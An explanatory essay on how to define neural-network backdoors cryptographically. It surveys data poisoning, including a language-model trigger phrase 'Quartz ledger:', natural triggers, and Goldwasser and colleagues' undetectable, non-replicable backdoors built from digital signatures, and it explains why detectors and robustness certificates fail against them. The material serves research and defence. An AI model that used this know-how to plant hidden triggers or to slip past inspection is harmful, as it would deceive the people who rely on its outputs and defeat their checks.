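# Defining a neural network backdoor by comparison with an honestly trained model

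## What is a backdoor, and why compare a network with an honestly trained one?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden mechanism that lets someone who knows a secret change the network's output, while the network behaves normally for everybody else. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training uses examples to set the weights, but people can learn very little from the finished weights about what the network will do on a given input. Training also takes computing power and expertise, so many organisations rely on weights they did not produce, either paying a specialist to train a network or downloading one that somebody else has trained.

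A backdoor in a neural network is hard to define because networks that nobody has tampered with also misbehave on odd inputs. Cryptographers address this by comparing the suspect network with those an honest trainer would have produced and asking whether anyone could tell the difference.

### The bank and its loan classifier

The cryptographic work *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) opens with the example of a bank that wants a classifier. A classifier is a function that gives every input one label from a fixed list. Here the input is a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount, and the label is "approve" or "refuse". The bank hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train the classifier. To check the result, the bank keeps some labelled applications to itself and counts how often the classifier labels them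 correctly.

Random spot checks measure a classifier's overall accuracy well, but they are likely to miss errors on rare inputs. If the classifier is wrong on one ordinary application in twenty, a few hundred examples will show it. If it is wrong on only one in a billion, a bank that tests 10,000 applications has about one chance in 100,000 of finding an error.

Snoogle can choose which rare inputs those are. It can build the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, say to the last few digits of the requested amount, always produces an approval. It can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which digits to change. This change is a trigger, which is an input, or a change to an input, that makes a network behave in an unwanted way it otherwise does not show. Snoogle computes the right digits for each customer from a secret called the backdoor key. Someone without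 the key is unlikely to find the right digits by accident, so the bank's accuracy figures stay as good as Snoogle promised.

### How people described backdoors before 2022

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described a backdoored network as one that does well on the user's own test data but fails on inputs with "some secret, attacker-chosen property", called the backdoor trigger. Its best-known example is a classifier for US street signs that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a particular sticker on it. When the trigger was a yellow Post-it note, the backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point.

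Gu and colleagues, like most later work, relied mainly on poisoning, in which the attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger and carry the wrong label. Ordinary training on this data then installs the backdoor. The same approach works on language models. In the worked example of *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Poisoned examples then teach it to repeat the user's suggestion whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". A working backdoor of this kind succeeds on nearly all prompts that contain the phrase, while accuracy on other prompts stays at about 0.88, unchanged from before the poisoning.

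These triggers are planted, meaning that someone deliberately built them into the network. The descriptions are clear enough to a reader who knows what the attacker did, but the user who receives the network has to infer that from its behaviour.

### Triggers without an attacker

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make an image classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In the usual formal version, the attacker starts with an input x that the network labels correctly and looks for a change δ, no larger than some small bound, such that the network labels x + δ incorrectly.

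More than a decade of work has not eliminated adversarial examples. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a standard image classifier's accuracy falls from 94.78% on ordinary test pictures to 0% when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Poor training data cannot be the whole explanation, because untrained networks are vulnerable too. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, whose weights were still at their random starting values, before anyone had a chance to plant a backdoor. They proved that, under mild assumptions about the architecture, one small computed step away from a given input is enough to flip the network's decision with probability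 at least 0.95.

An adversarial example of this sort works on one input, while a backdoor trigger, such as a sticker or a phrase, works on many. Honestly trained networks can also be fooled by a single alteration that works on many inputs. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 downloaded networks that, as far as anyone knew, came from clean data and standard training. They found 315 fixed alterations that behaved like backdoor triggers, with at least one in every network. In one image classifier, a patch of roughly 22 by 22 pixels, under 1% of the picture, caused 93.82% of 50,000 test images to be assigned to a single class. The planted patch they showed for comparison covered about five times the area. In a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification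 of 90% of the test reviews.

Triggers like these, which arise in honest training without anyone intending them, are natural triggers. Tao and colleagues attribute them mainly to the composition of the training data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, found more examples in language models for computer code, across 44 combinations of model, task and target label. These natural triggers were less reliable than planted ones. They were also harder to spot, because inputs containing them looked much like clean inputs inside the model.

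For general-purpose language models, even "unwanted" becomes hard to define. Hughes, Xing and colleagues give an example in a 2026 post on finding backdoors: a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. The mechanism is much like a backdoor's, but nobody objects to the behavior. They conclude that a search for arbitrary backdoors will raise many false alarms.

There is good evidence that this happens in practice. TrojAI, a US government research programme, generated 19,264 trained models, about half of them with planted triggers, and had research teams try to identify which models had them. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), false alarms were a major issue throughout. The programme began with the informal definition that a backdoor makes a network behave in a specific way when a specific trigger appears. But a network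 that keeps getting one category wrong may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained, and an adversarial patch can look just like a planted trigger. The organisers tried to keep these cases apart by making their models as accurate and robust as they reasonably could, but the confusion still affected the results.

Goldwasser and colleagues argued that planted triggers differ from natural adversarial examples in four ways. Finding a planted trigger requires the key, while anyone can search for a natural adversarial example. A dishonest trainer can plant triggers even when the honest procedure would have returned a network with no adversarial examples. Checking that the trainer carried out every step of the computation does not rule them out, since tampering with the random numbers can be enough to plant them. Planted triggers also need smaller changes to the input. If an input consists of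 d numbers, they need a change of about d<sup>ε</sup> for some small ε, compared with about √d for natural adversarial examples. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2.5 compared with 100.

The difference in size is the weakest of the four. The figure √d comes from a geometric argument that applies to almost any classifier, and much smaller changes can fool particular networks. In the networks that Daniely and Mehalel studied, the size of the change that flips the decision does not grow with the size of the input. A small trigger is therefore poor evidence that somebody planted it. The other three differences concern what the trainer knows and did, which a user cannot learn from the network's mistakes.

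### Honest training has many possible results

If misbehaviour alone cannot show that a trainer cheated, we can compare the suspect network with the one an honest trainer would have delivered. Gu and colleagues wrote of "the honestly trained model" and described backdoored inputs as those on which it and the backdoored model give different answers. The problem with this phrase is that it assumes there is only one honestly trained model.

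Training is a random procedure. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list where the randomness comes from:

- the starting values of the weights
- the order in which the examples arrive
- random flips and crops of the training images
- dropout and similar methods, which add random operations inside the network during training
- small variations in the low-level software that does the arithmetic

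Summers and Dinneen trained image classifiers repeatedly, varying one source of randomness at a time. The networks were all honestly trained and had almost the same accuracy, about 90%, yet two of them typically gave different labels to about 10.7% of the 10,000 test images, or over a thousand images. Summers and Dinneen then held every source of randomness fixed and changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. The final networks varied nearly as much as before.

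Robustness can vary far more than accuracy does. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Accuracy averaged 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then took 100 test images per network and tried to prove that no adversarial example lay within a small distance of each. On average they succeeded for 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. (A failed proof does not mean that an adversarial example exists, as the software had only five minutes per image.) Ten networks is a small sample, but the spread is large. A bank that received one of the less robust networks and compared it with one of the more robust ones might well wrongly suspect foul play.

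Honest training means running a specified procedure as promised. The procedure is randomised, so it yields a probability distribution over networks rather than a single correct result. A dishonest trainer's tampered procedure also yields a distribution. Honestly trained networks differ from one another, so a difference between the delivered network and one of them doesn't prove tampering. We can instead compare the two distributions.

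### Telling two distributions apart

Before 2022, researchers who called a backdoor undetectable generally meant that it evaded the detectors of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues complained that the field used the word "in a colloquial way", and that this led to "cat-and-mouse games", in which one group announces a better detector and another responds with a better backdoor. Their closest predecessors, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, had asserted that their hand-built backdoors left no artifacts. Their evidence was that the backdoors evaded existing defences, which does not show that they would evade future ones. Settling whether a backdoor is undetectable requires a statement about every possible detector, including those that nobody has invented.

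Cryptography has a standard way to make such statements. A distinguisher is an algorithm that receives a network and either raises an alarm or stays silent. Its advantage is the difference between its chance of raising an alarm on a planted network and its chance of raising one on an honest network:

advantage = | Pr[alarm on a planted network] − Pr[alarm on an honest network] |

Suppose training can return only three networks, A, B and C. Honest training returns them with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and dishonest training with probabilities 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21. A distinguisher that flags B and C flags 50% of honestly trained networks and 52% of dishonestly trained ones, so its advantage is 0.02. If a fair coin decides which trainer delivers the network, a user who relies on this distinguisher will identify the right trainer 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A distinguisher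 that flags every network catches all the dishonestly trained ones, but its advantage is zero because it also flags all the honestly trained ones.

No distinguisher can do better than 0.02 in this example. This limit is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability for each network: (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.02. For networks with continuous weights, an integral replaces the sum. When the distance is small, the distributions are statistically close, and even unlimited computing power does not help a distinguisher. The same limit applies to every other property of the networks. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) give the example of an honest procedure whose classifiers distinguish cats from dogs with 99% accuracy. If the distance is ε, the planted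 classifiers must have an accuracy of at least 99% − ε.

Computational closeness guarantees only that nobody can tell the two distributions apart in a feasible amount of time. The distributions may be far apart, and may even have no network in common, so that someone with unlimited time could always tell them apart. Cryptographers make "feasible" precise with a number n, the security parameter, which can be thought of as the size of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If an algorithm takes n³ steps, doubling n multiplies the work by eight. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, adding one to n doubles the work, which soon exceeds what any computer can do.

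The advantage also has to be negligible, meaning it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse power of n. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not. This threshold is useful in practice because repeating an attack a polynomial number of times cannot turn a negligible chance of success into a substantial one. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable when every polynomial-time distinguisher, including those that make random choices, has a negligible advantage.

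Computational closeness depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, so a fast method for solving them could expose the backdoor. Statistical closeness keeps the backdoor hidden without that assumption, but it may leave a small, non-negligible advantage in telling the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, as in the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues. The 2022 definition uses computational closeness, measured against a training procedure named in advance.

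## What does the 2022 definition of an undetectable backdoor require?

Goldwasser and colleagues define what the key holder can do separately from what everyone else must be unable to do. They also define non-replicability, which concerns people who have seen some triggered inputs and want to make more.

### What the key holder can do

Take a classifier with two labels, −1 for "refuse" and 1 for "approve", whose inputs are lists of d numbers. The honest training procedure, Train, draws labelled examples from a data distribution D. For the bank, D is the stream of loan applications together with the correct decisions. Train returns a classifier h:

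h ← Train<sup>D</sup>(1ⁿ)

The arrow stands for one run of the procedure, and n is the security parameter. Train must finish in time polynomial in n. (Cryptographers write 1ⁿ, a string of n ones, so that the algorithm's input is n symbols long.)

Definition 4.1 describes a backdoor as two polynomial-time algorithms, Backdoor and Activate, together with a distance bound γ and a set S of inputs on which the backdoor works.

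- Backdoor is a training procedure that returns a planted classifier h̃ and a backdoor key bk: (h̃, bk) ← Backdoor<sup>D</sup>(1ⁿ).
- Activate uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ = Activate(x; bk), with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ.
- For every x in S, the planted classifier gives x′ the opposite label: h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

Snoogle would run Backdoor once, before delivery, and Activate once for each customer of its profile-cleaning service. The bound γ is the most that the cleaned application can differ from the original.

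The trigger flips the planted classifier's own answer, whether or not that answer was right. If h̃ labelled x correctly, x′ is an adversarial example, but if h̃ had wrongly refused a good customer, the trigger corrects the mistake. For networks that output a number between −1 and 1, Definition 4.2 lets the key holder choose the result. Activate also takes a target, −1 or 1, and the output must be within a tolerance β of it.

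Definition 4.1 does not require the key to be necessary for activating the backdoor. Remark 4.3 allows the key to contain a complete copy of h̃, so Activate may study the network and search for an adversarial example, as an outsider could. Some honestly trained networks therefore also meet the definition. Bogdanov and colleagues later added a condition that the key holder must outperform every efficient outsider.

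A very crude design also qualifies as a backdoor. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) describe a network that checks the last digits of the input for a password. If the password is there, the network outputs whatever label the customer has requested in the neighbouring digits. Otherwise it behaves normally. They point out that anyone who reads the network's code will see the password check, and that anyone who learns the password can use it on every input. Undetectability deals with the first fault and non-replicability with the second.

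### What everybody else must be unable to do

Definition 4.6 compares the classifiers that Train returns with those that Backdoor returns. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution D and every polynomial-time distinguisher A,

| Pr[A raises an alarm on h̃] − Pr[A raises an alarm on h] | ≤ negl(n)

where negl(n) stands for a negligible quantity. The probabilities cover all the random choices in training, in the making of the key and in the distinguisher. The distinguisher never receives bk.

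The dishonest trainer first commits to the algorithm Backdoor, and the guarantee must then hold against every efficient distinguisher, including one written by someone who knows that algorithm. Only the trainer's random choices stay secret. If the trainer used the same password in every network, a distinguisher could have that password written into its code and find the backdoor with a single query.

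Kalavasis and colleagues use this point to reject a more sophisticated design, in which the trainer hides a logical formula in the network and anyone who can make the formula true can use the backdoor. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve all such formulas. But if Backdoor always plants the same formula, some distinguisher has the solution to that formula written into it. The existence of this distinguisher violates the definition, even if nobody knows how to write it. The trainer therefore has to draw puzzles at random and assume that they are hard on average, which is a stronger assumption than that some puzzles are hard.

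The condition "for every data distribution" is also strict. A trainer who could hide backdoors in loan classifiers but not in street-sign classifiers would not satisfy Definition 4.6, even though the backdoor in a bank's loan classifier would still be hidden.

### Three levels of access

How much a distinguisher can find out depends on what it may look at. Goldwasser and colleagues define three versions of undetectability:

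- **White-box:** the distinguisher receives a complete description of the network, including every weight.
- **Black-box:** the distinguisher may submit inputs of its choice and see the outputs, but nothing else.
- **Statistic-access:** the distinguisher learns only averages over D, such as the error rate. For each statistic q in some family Q, the average of q(h(X), Y), where X is a random input and Y its correct label, may differ between honest and planted classifiers by at most ε.

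The names describe what the user can inspect. Much of the security literature uses "black-box" and "white-box" for what the attacker can see.

White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) explains that a white-box distinguisher can check everything a black-box one can, because it has the weights and can run the network on any input. The converse is false. The password network's backdoor is easy to see in the code but hard to find through queries alone. If the password is a random string of n bits, a distinguisher that makes k queries has at most a k/2ⁿ chance of hitting it. With n = 128, a trillion queries succeed with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁷.

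Black-box undetectability in turn implies statistical undetectability, as long as the distinguisher can draw examples from D and compute q. If q takes values between 0 and 1, the distinguisher can draw one labelled example (x, y), submit x to the network and output 1 with probability q(h(x), y). Its advantage equals the gap between the honest and planted averages, so that gap must be negligible. The converse again fails. For example, a planted classifier might always approve one publicly known application that every honestly trained classifier refuses. If this application appears in one of every billion draws from D, approving it changes the average of any such q by at most a billionth, but a single query exposes the difference.

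Informal accounts of black-box undetectability can mislead because they differ from Definition 4.6. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce it as the difficulty of finding any input on which the planted classifier differs from the naturally trained one, and *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) summarises it in much the same way. But honestly trained networks often disagree with one another, as Summers and Dinneen found, so an input on which two networks differ is easy to find and does not show that either has a backdoor. The informal version suits a trainer who edits one particular honest classifier, as in the construction from digital signatures. If no efficient algorithm can find an input that the edit affects, none can tell the edited classifier from the original by querying it, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable.

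At all three levels, the distinguisher must judge the network without seeing a triggered input. Christiano and colleagues study a different game, in which the defender receives one input and must decide whether it is a trigger.

### Can an observer copy the trigger?

Suppose the bank catches a few of Snoogle's customers and compares their applications before and after cleaning, hoping to work out the mechanism. A rival company might try the same in order to start its own service. Goldwasser and colleagues note that non-replicability, combined with black-box undetectability, stops both.

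Definition 4.7 formalizes this by comparing two worlds. In each, Backdoor produces a classifier h̃, and an attacker without the key must find two inputs, x\* and x̃\*, within distance γ of each other that h̃ labels differently.

- In the **ideal world**, the attacker receives only h̃.
- In the **real world**, the attacker also has the use of Activate. It may submit a polynomial number of inputs, choosing each one after seeing the earlier results, and it receives their triggered versions x̃₁, x̃₂ and so on.

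Write p<sub>ideal</sub> and p<sub>real</sub> for the attacker's chances of success. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient real-world attacker, some efficient ideal-world attacker does about as well:

p<sub>real</sub> − p<sub>ideal</sub> ≤ negl(n)

Goldwasser and colleagues require x̃\* to differ from every triggered input the attacker has received, so that the real-world attacker can't succeed by handing back what it was shown. Requiring only that x\* differ from every input the attacker submitted would be too weak. The attacker could submit x₁, receive the triggered version x̃₁, and pick another ordinary input x\* close to x̃₁. Since x\* has no trigger, it probably has the same label as x₁, so the pair (x\*, x̃₁) would count as a success even though the attacker had only reused a triggered input it was given.

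This rule excludes only exact copies, so if a trigger still works after a change to some irrelevant digit, the attacker can present the changed version as new. Where adversarial examples are otherwise hard to find, a non-replicable trigger therefore has to be fragile. For example, a sticker that works on any stop sign from any angle would not qualify.

#### Why the definition is comparative

The definition compares the attacker's success with and without access to Activate, because the planted classifier may have adversarial examples that have nothing to do with the backdoor. These might make it impossible to satisfy a simpler requirement that the attacker never find a new pair (Remark 4.8). If an outsider can find a suitable pair 30% of the time without help, access to Activate must not raise that figure by more than a negligible amount.

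The drawback is that the condition holds automatically when p<sub>ideal</sub> is close to 1, which an attacker can arrange. The attacker chooses both inputs, and Definition 4.1 allows any list of real numbers as an input. Say the attacker has one approved application and one refused application. The point halfway between them gets one label or the other, so one half of the line between them still has different labels at its two ends. The attacker keeps that half and repeats. After 20 steps the two ends are about a million times closer together, and they are soon within γ of each other.

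The password network therefore meets the literal wording of Definition 4.7, even though a single triggered application reveals the password. Non-replicability means what its name suggests only if x\* comes from a set of inputs near which adversarial examples are hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the definition with such a case, a training method that is robust to adversarial examples. In that case, planted triggers exist, but an outsider cannot find a new one even after seeing many others. Their proof for the signature construction also establishes more than the literal definition requires, because anyone who made a new trigger of the planted kind would have forged a digital signature.

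### A comparison of trainers

"Undetectable" describes the procedure Backdoor in relation to the procedure Train, so it does not classify individual networks as clean or backdoored. In the earlier example with three possible networks, both trainers could return A, B or C. If the bank receives B, it cannot tell from B alone which trainer produced it.

An undetectable backdoor must leave average accuracy almost exactly the same as honest training would, so the bank's accuracy test is little help in detecting it. Suppose honest classifiers were right on 95% of applications on average and planted ones on 94%. A distinguisher that tries one labelled application and raises an alarm if the classifier gets it wrong would have an advantage of 0.01, which is not negligible. The same requirement applies to anything else the bank can measure efficiently with the access it has, such as the refusal rate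 for a given age group or the success rate of a standard search for adversarial examples.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that triggered inputs must have "vanishing density" in D, meaning that they almost never turn up by chance. This follows if honest classifiers almost never make mistakes. If honest classifiers are wrong on 5% of applications, measuring accuracy alone can't rule out triggered inputs within that 5%, so other tests are needed.

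### Everything depends on which Train is named

A claim that a backdoor is undetectable must specify which honest training procedure, Train, it imitates. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a black-box undetectable backdoor exists for every Train, assuming secure digital signatures exist. Their white-box results cover only particular procedures, such as one that starts with random features and leaves them untrained.

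Kalavasis and colleagues obtain white-box undetectability for a much wider range of networks by choosing a different Train. Their honest trainer trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it, rewriting it so that it computes nearly the same function but its code is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets or private training data. The planted network is indistinguishable from other obfuscated networks. But a bank that had ordered an ordinary network would have reason to suspect an obfuscated one, and the theorem does not cover the comparison between planted and ordinary networks. Goldwasser and colleagues had raised the same objection to earlier work by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, whose tampered models were obfuscated programs unlike anything natural training returns.

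The user of a network downloaded from a public site may not know what Train was. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) observe that such networks have no canonical distribution of clean weights, and they construct one by adding random noise to some of the weights of a single benign network. The noise is small enough that no label changes, under an assumption about how decisively the network classifies its inputs. They prove that telling their backdoored networks from these noisy clean ones is as hard as a statistical problem that researchers believe is intractable. Their standard is looser than the one in Definition 4.6, because a distinguisher's advantage must shrink towards zero as the network grows but need not be negligible.

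Choudhary and colleagues argue that using an artificial reference does not weaken the result. The noisy networks classify every input as the benign one does, so a correct detector must pass them, and an efficient detector that passes them will also pass nearly all the planted ones. This rules out an efficient detector that is right about every network. But the bank only needs a detector that is right about the networks honest trainers actually deliver. If honest trainers never add this kind of noise, a detector that reacted to the noise itself might catch the planted networks and cause few false alarms in practice, and the proof does not rule this out.

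### Why an undetectable backdoor blocks certificates of robustness

The bank might stop looking for backdoors and instead ask for a certificate that no small change to an application can alter the decision. The certificate would cover both planted and natural triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that undetectable backdoors also obstruct this kind of certification.

A classifier that uses both labels cannot be robust everywhere, because the halving procedure above always finds two close inputs with different labels. Robustness is therefore defined only on a set S of inputs that matter, such as clear-cut applications. A classifier is robust if no change of size γ or less to any input in S alters its label.

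1. Suppose that Train is an ideal method whose classifiers are always robust.
2. Suppose that Train has an undetectable backdoor that works on S with changes no larger than γ. By Definition 4.1, every input in S has a close neighbour to which the planted classifier gives the opposite label. Planted classifiers are therefore never robust.
3. Suppose that an efficient certifier exists which approves every robust classifier (it is complete) and no others (it is sound).
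4. The certifier approves every classifier from Train and rejects every classifier from Backdoor. Used as a distinguisher, it has an advantage of 1.
5. This contradicts undetectability, so no such certifier exists.

Tolerating some mistakes does not help much. A certifier that approves 90% of the honest classifiers and 5% of the planted ones still has an advantage of 0.85. A certifier that never wrongly approves a classifier is possible, but because it approves no planted classifiers, it can approve only a negligible share of the honest ones, which makes it almost useless.

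Goldwasser and colleagues say that this reasoning applies to any future robust training method. That is true for certifiers that only query the network, provided that robustness is meant to cover changes as large as the backdoor needs, because every Train has a black-box undetectable backdoor. A certifier that reads the weights is a white-box distinguisher, so ruling it out by this argument requires a white-box undetectable backdoor for the robust method in question. The 2022 results supply these only for particular procedures. The argument also doesn't rule out defenses that alter the network or its outputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it.

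The same reasoning can also help the bank. On honestly trained digit classifiers, Le and Cao's proofs of robustness succeeded for just over half of the test images. If a planted classifier had a trigger that worked on every test image within the same small distance, all of those proofs would fail. A distinguisher could pick a test image at random, attempt the proof and raise an alarm if it failed, which would give it an advantage of about 0.54. The definition concerns ever larger n, so it does not strictly apply to ten small networks, and a trainer could evade this test by using larger changes or by leaving the provable images out of S. But if an efficient method often proves honest networks robust, a backdoor that breaks that robustness cannot be undetectable to someone who can run the method.

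## How can any classifier be given a backdoor that queries never reveal?

Goldwasser and colleagues prove by construction that every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The trainer first obtains an ordinary classifier, then attaches a circuit that checks each input for a rare pattern. If the pattern is present, the circuit replaces the classifier's answer with one chosen by whoever prepared the input. Otherwise, the answer goes through unchanged. Attaching the circuit requires no training data, so a trainer can also add the backdoor to a network that somebody else trained.

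The pattern has to be so rare that a tester never finds it by chance, but a small change to any input must be enough to produce it.

### A checksum as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple version that uses a checksum, a short value computed from a longer piece of data. Take a network N whose input is a list of d numbers. The trainer divides the d positions into n groups of about equal size, with n much smaller than d, and draws n secret random bits v₁, …, vₙ. The parity of a group is 1 if it contains an odd number of non-negative numbers and 0 if it contains an even number. An input passes the check if

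parity of group i = vᵢ for every i from 1 to n

For example, let the secret bits be 1, 0, 0 and the input be (5, 2), (−1, 4), (−3, −6), with brackets marking the groups. The groups contain two, one and zero non-negative numbers, so their parities are 0, 1, 0. The first two parities don't match the secret bits. Changing 2 to −2 and 4 to −4 makes them match, so the input passes.

Any given input passes with probability 2<sup>−n</sup> over the choice of secret bits, because each of the n groups has an even chance of matching. But anyone who knows the bits can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most n numbers, one in each group that does not match.

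The new network N′ gives the same answer as N when an input fails the check. When an input passes, N′ outputs the sign of one number in the input, whose position the trainer picked in advance. The key holder sets that sign to get the desired label and then corrects the parities using other numbers, changing at most n + 1 numbers in all. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest thinking of n as about 2,048. The input must then contain many more numbers than that. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is long enough, with 150,528 numbers.

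Like the password in the earlier example, the checksum already hides the backdoor from queries, because a tester is very unlikely to submit an input that passes. It also has the same two weaknesses:

- **It is visible.** N′ contains gates that compute the parities and compare them with the secret bits. Anyone who reads the network can find these gates and copy the bits.
- **It is replicable.** Someone who knows the grouping needs only one triggered input, because its parities are the secret bits. Even without the grouping, each parity condition is a linear equation, so standard linear algebra recovers both the groups and the bits from enough varied examples.

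### Replacing the checksum with a digital signature

A digital signature scheme lets one person sign messages in a way that everybody can check and nobody else can imitate. It consists of three efficient algorithms:

- Gen produces a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk.
- Sign uses sk to compute a signature σ for a message m.
- Verify uses vk to accept or reject σ as a signature of m.

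The scheme is strongly unforgeable if an efficient attacker without sk has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid pair of message and signature, even after obtaining signatures on many messages of its choice. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on these functions.

Theorem 5.4 uses a signature scheme to plant a backdoor in any classifier h. It treats the input as a string of d bits with three parts, x = (w, y, σ). The main content is w, y is a single bit, and σ is the last n bits, where n is the length of a signature. The planted classifier h̃ contains the verification key:

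- h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)<sup>y</sup> if Verify accepts σ as a signature of (w, y)
- h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To get a loan approved, Snoogle sets y to 0, signs (w, y) with the backdoor key sk and writes the signature into the last n bits. To get one refused, it sets y to 1 instead. The content w stays the same and at most n + 1 bits change, so the triggered input lies within a Euclidean distance of √(n + 1) of the original. The signature covers w, so copying it onto a different customer's application does not work.

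The signature has to fit in a part of the input that can be changed without anyone noticing. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, equivalent to about 154 decimal digits. A photograph or a long financial record could hold one, but the last few digits of a loan amount could not.

#### Why queries reveal nothing

The classifiers h and h̃ give the same answer on every input that lacks a valid signature. The tester has not been given any signatures, so they can tell the classifiers apart only by submitting an input with a forged one.

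The proof shows that an efficient tester that could detect the backdoor could also be used to forge signatures. Suppose such a tester could distinguish backdoored classifiers from honest ones with advantage a. A forger who has only the verification key vk could train an honest classifier, run the tester on it and apply Verify to every input the tester submits. With probability at least a, one of those inputs would contain a valid signature. The signature scheme is unforgeable, so a must be negligible.

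The verification key is designed to be public, so even a complete description of h̃ does not help anyone find an input on which it differs from h. A bank that has read the network and knows about the backdoor cannot trigger it.

#### Why triggered inputs do not help an imitator

Non-replicability compares an attacker who can request triggered inputs with one who has only the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the second attacker can do about as well as the first by running the first attacker's algorithm on a classifier with a different key:

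1. The second attacker receives h̃, which contains vk but not sk.
2. It generates a new key pair, sk′ and vk′, and replaces vk with vk′ in its copy of the classifier.
3. It runs the first attacker's algorithm on this copy. Whenever the algorithm requests a triggered input, the second attacker makes one by signing with sk′. The copy is just like any other planted classifier, so the algorithm succeeds as often as usual.
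4. The algorithm outputs a close pair, x\* and x̃\*, with different labels. The definition requires x̃\* to differ from every triggered input the algorithm received. If x̃\* contained a valid signature it would be a forgery, so its label almost certainly comes from h.
5. The original classifier contains the same h, so the pair works there too.

For classifiers, the last step also requires x\* to have no valid signature. Definition 4.7 does not ensure this, because it allows an attacker to return a triggered input as x\* and the untriggered original as x̃\*. Excluding such pairs fixes this problem. The version of the definition for numerical outputs does not have it, because that version concerns only the output on x̃\*.

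### Why inspection still exposes the backdoor

The signature verifier runs alongside the original classifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise it. Ordinary training does not produce a component that checks signatures, so a distinguisher that can read the network looks for such a component and has an advantage close to 1. The bank would then know that Snoogle had cheated and could disconnect the verifier.

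Goldwasser and colleagues also describe verifiers that fit into four layers of a neural network, so adding one would not deepen a network that already has at least four layers. These verifiers are based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The researchers expect the resulting network to look more like a naturally trained one, but they cannot prove that it is undetectable.

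Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights, leaves every weight unchanged. The rewritten network computes the same function and is only a constant factor larger.

### What happened when researchers built one

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a signature backdoor for image classifiers and measured its effect. They used ResNet-18, a standard image network, and two public datasets, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger images in a thousand classes). The signatures were invisible to the eye.

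| Images | Accuracy on unaltered images, clean classifier | Accuracy with an invalid signature, planted classifier | Accuracy with a valid signature, planted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

A valid signature pushes accuracy on CIFAR-10 far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing, because the verifier replaces right answers with wrong ones. The clean classifier also scored 92.29% on the altered images, so the 0.03-point difference comes from altering the images and does not reveal the backdoor.

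A non-replicable trigger has to be fragile, and Ngo and colleagues report that one wrong pixel stops theirs from working. They assume that the attacker's image reaches the system unprocessed. Compressing or resizing the image on the way would probably disable the trigger.

The signature also had to fit in the image. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes and fitted into both kinds of image. A signature from Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, is 2,420 bytes, which was too large for a CIFAR-10 image.

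The main drawback was that the backdoor slowed classification. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet pictures, extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 needed to classify an image. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, which are slower to begin with, and Ngo and colleagues expect parallel computing to reduce it. Black-box undetectability concerns only a classifier's outputs, so the theorem does not cover this delay. The system has to check every input for a signature, so a customer who timed the outputs might notice something odd.

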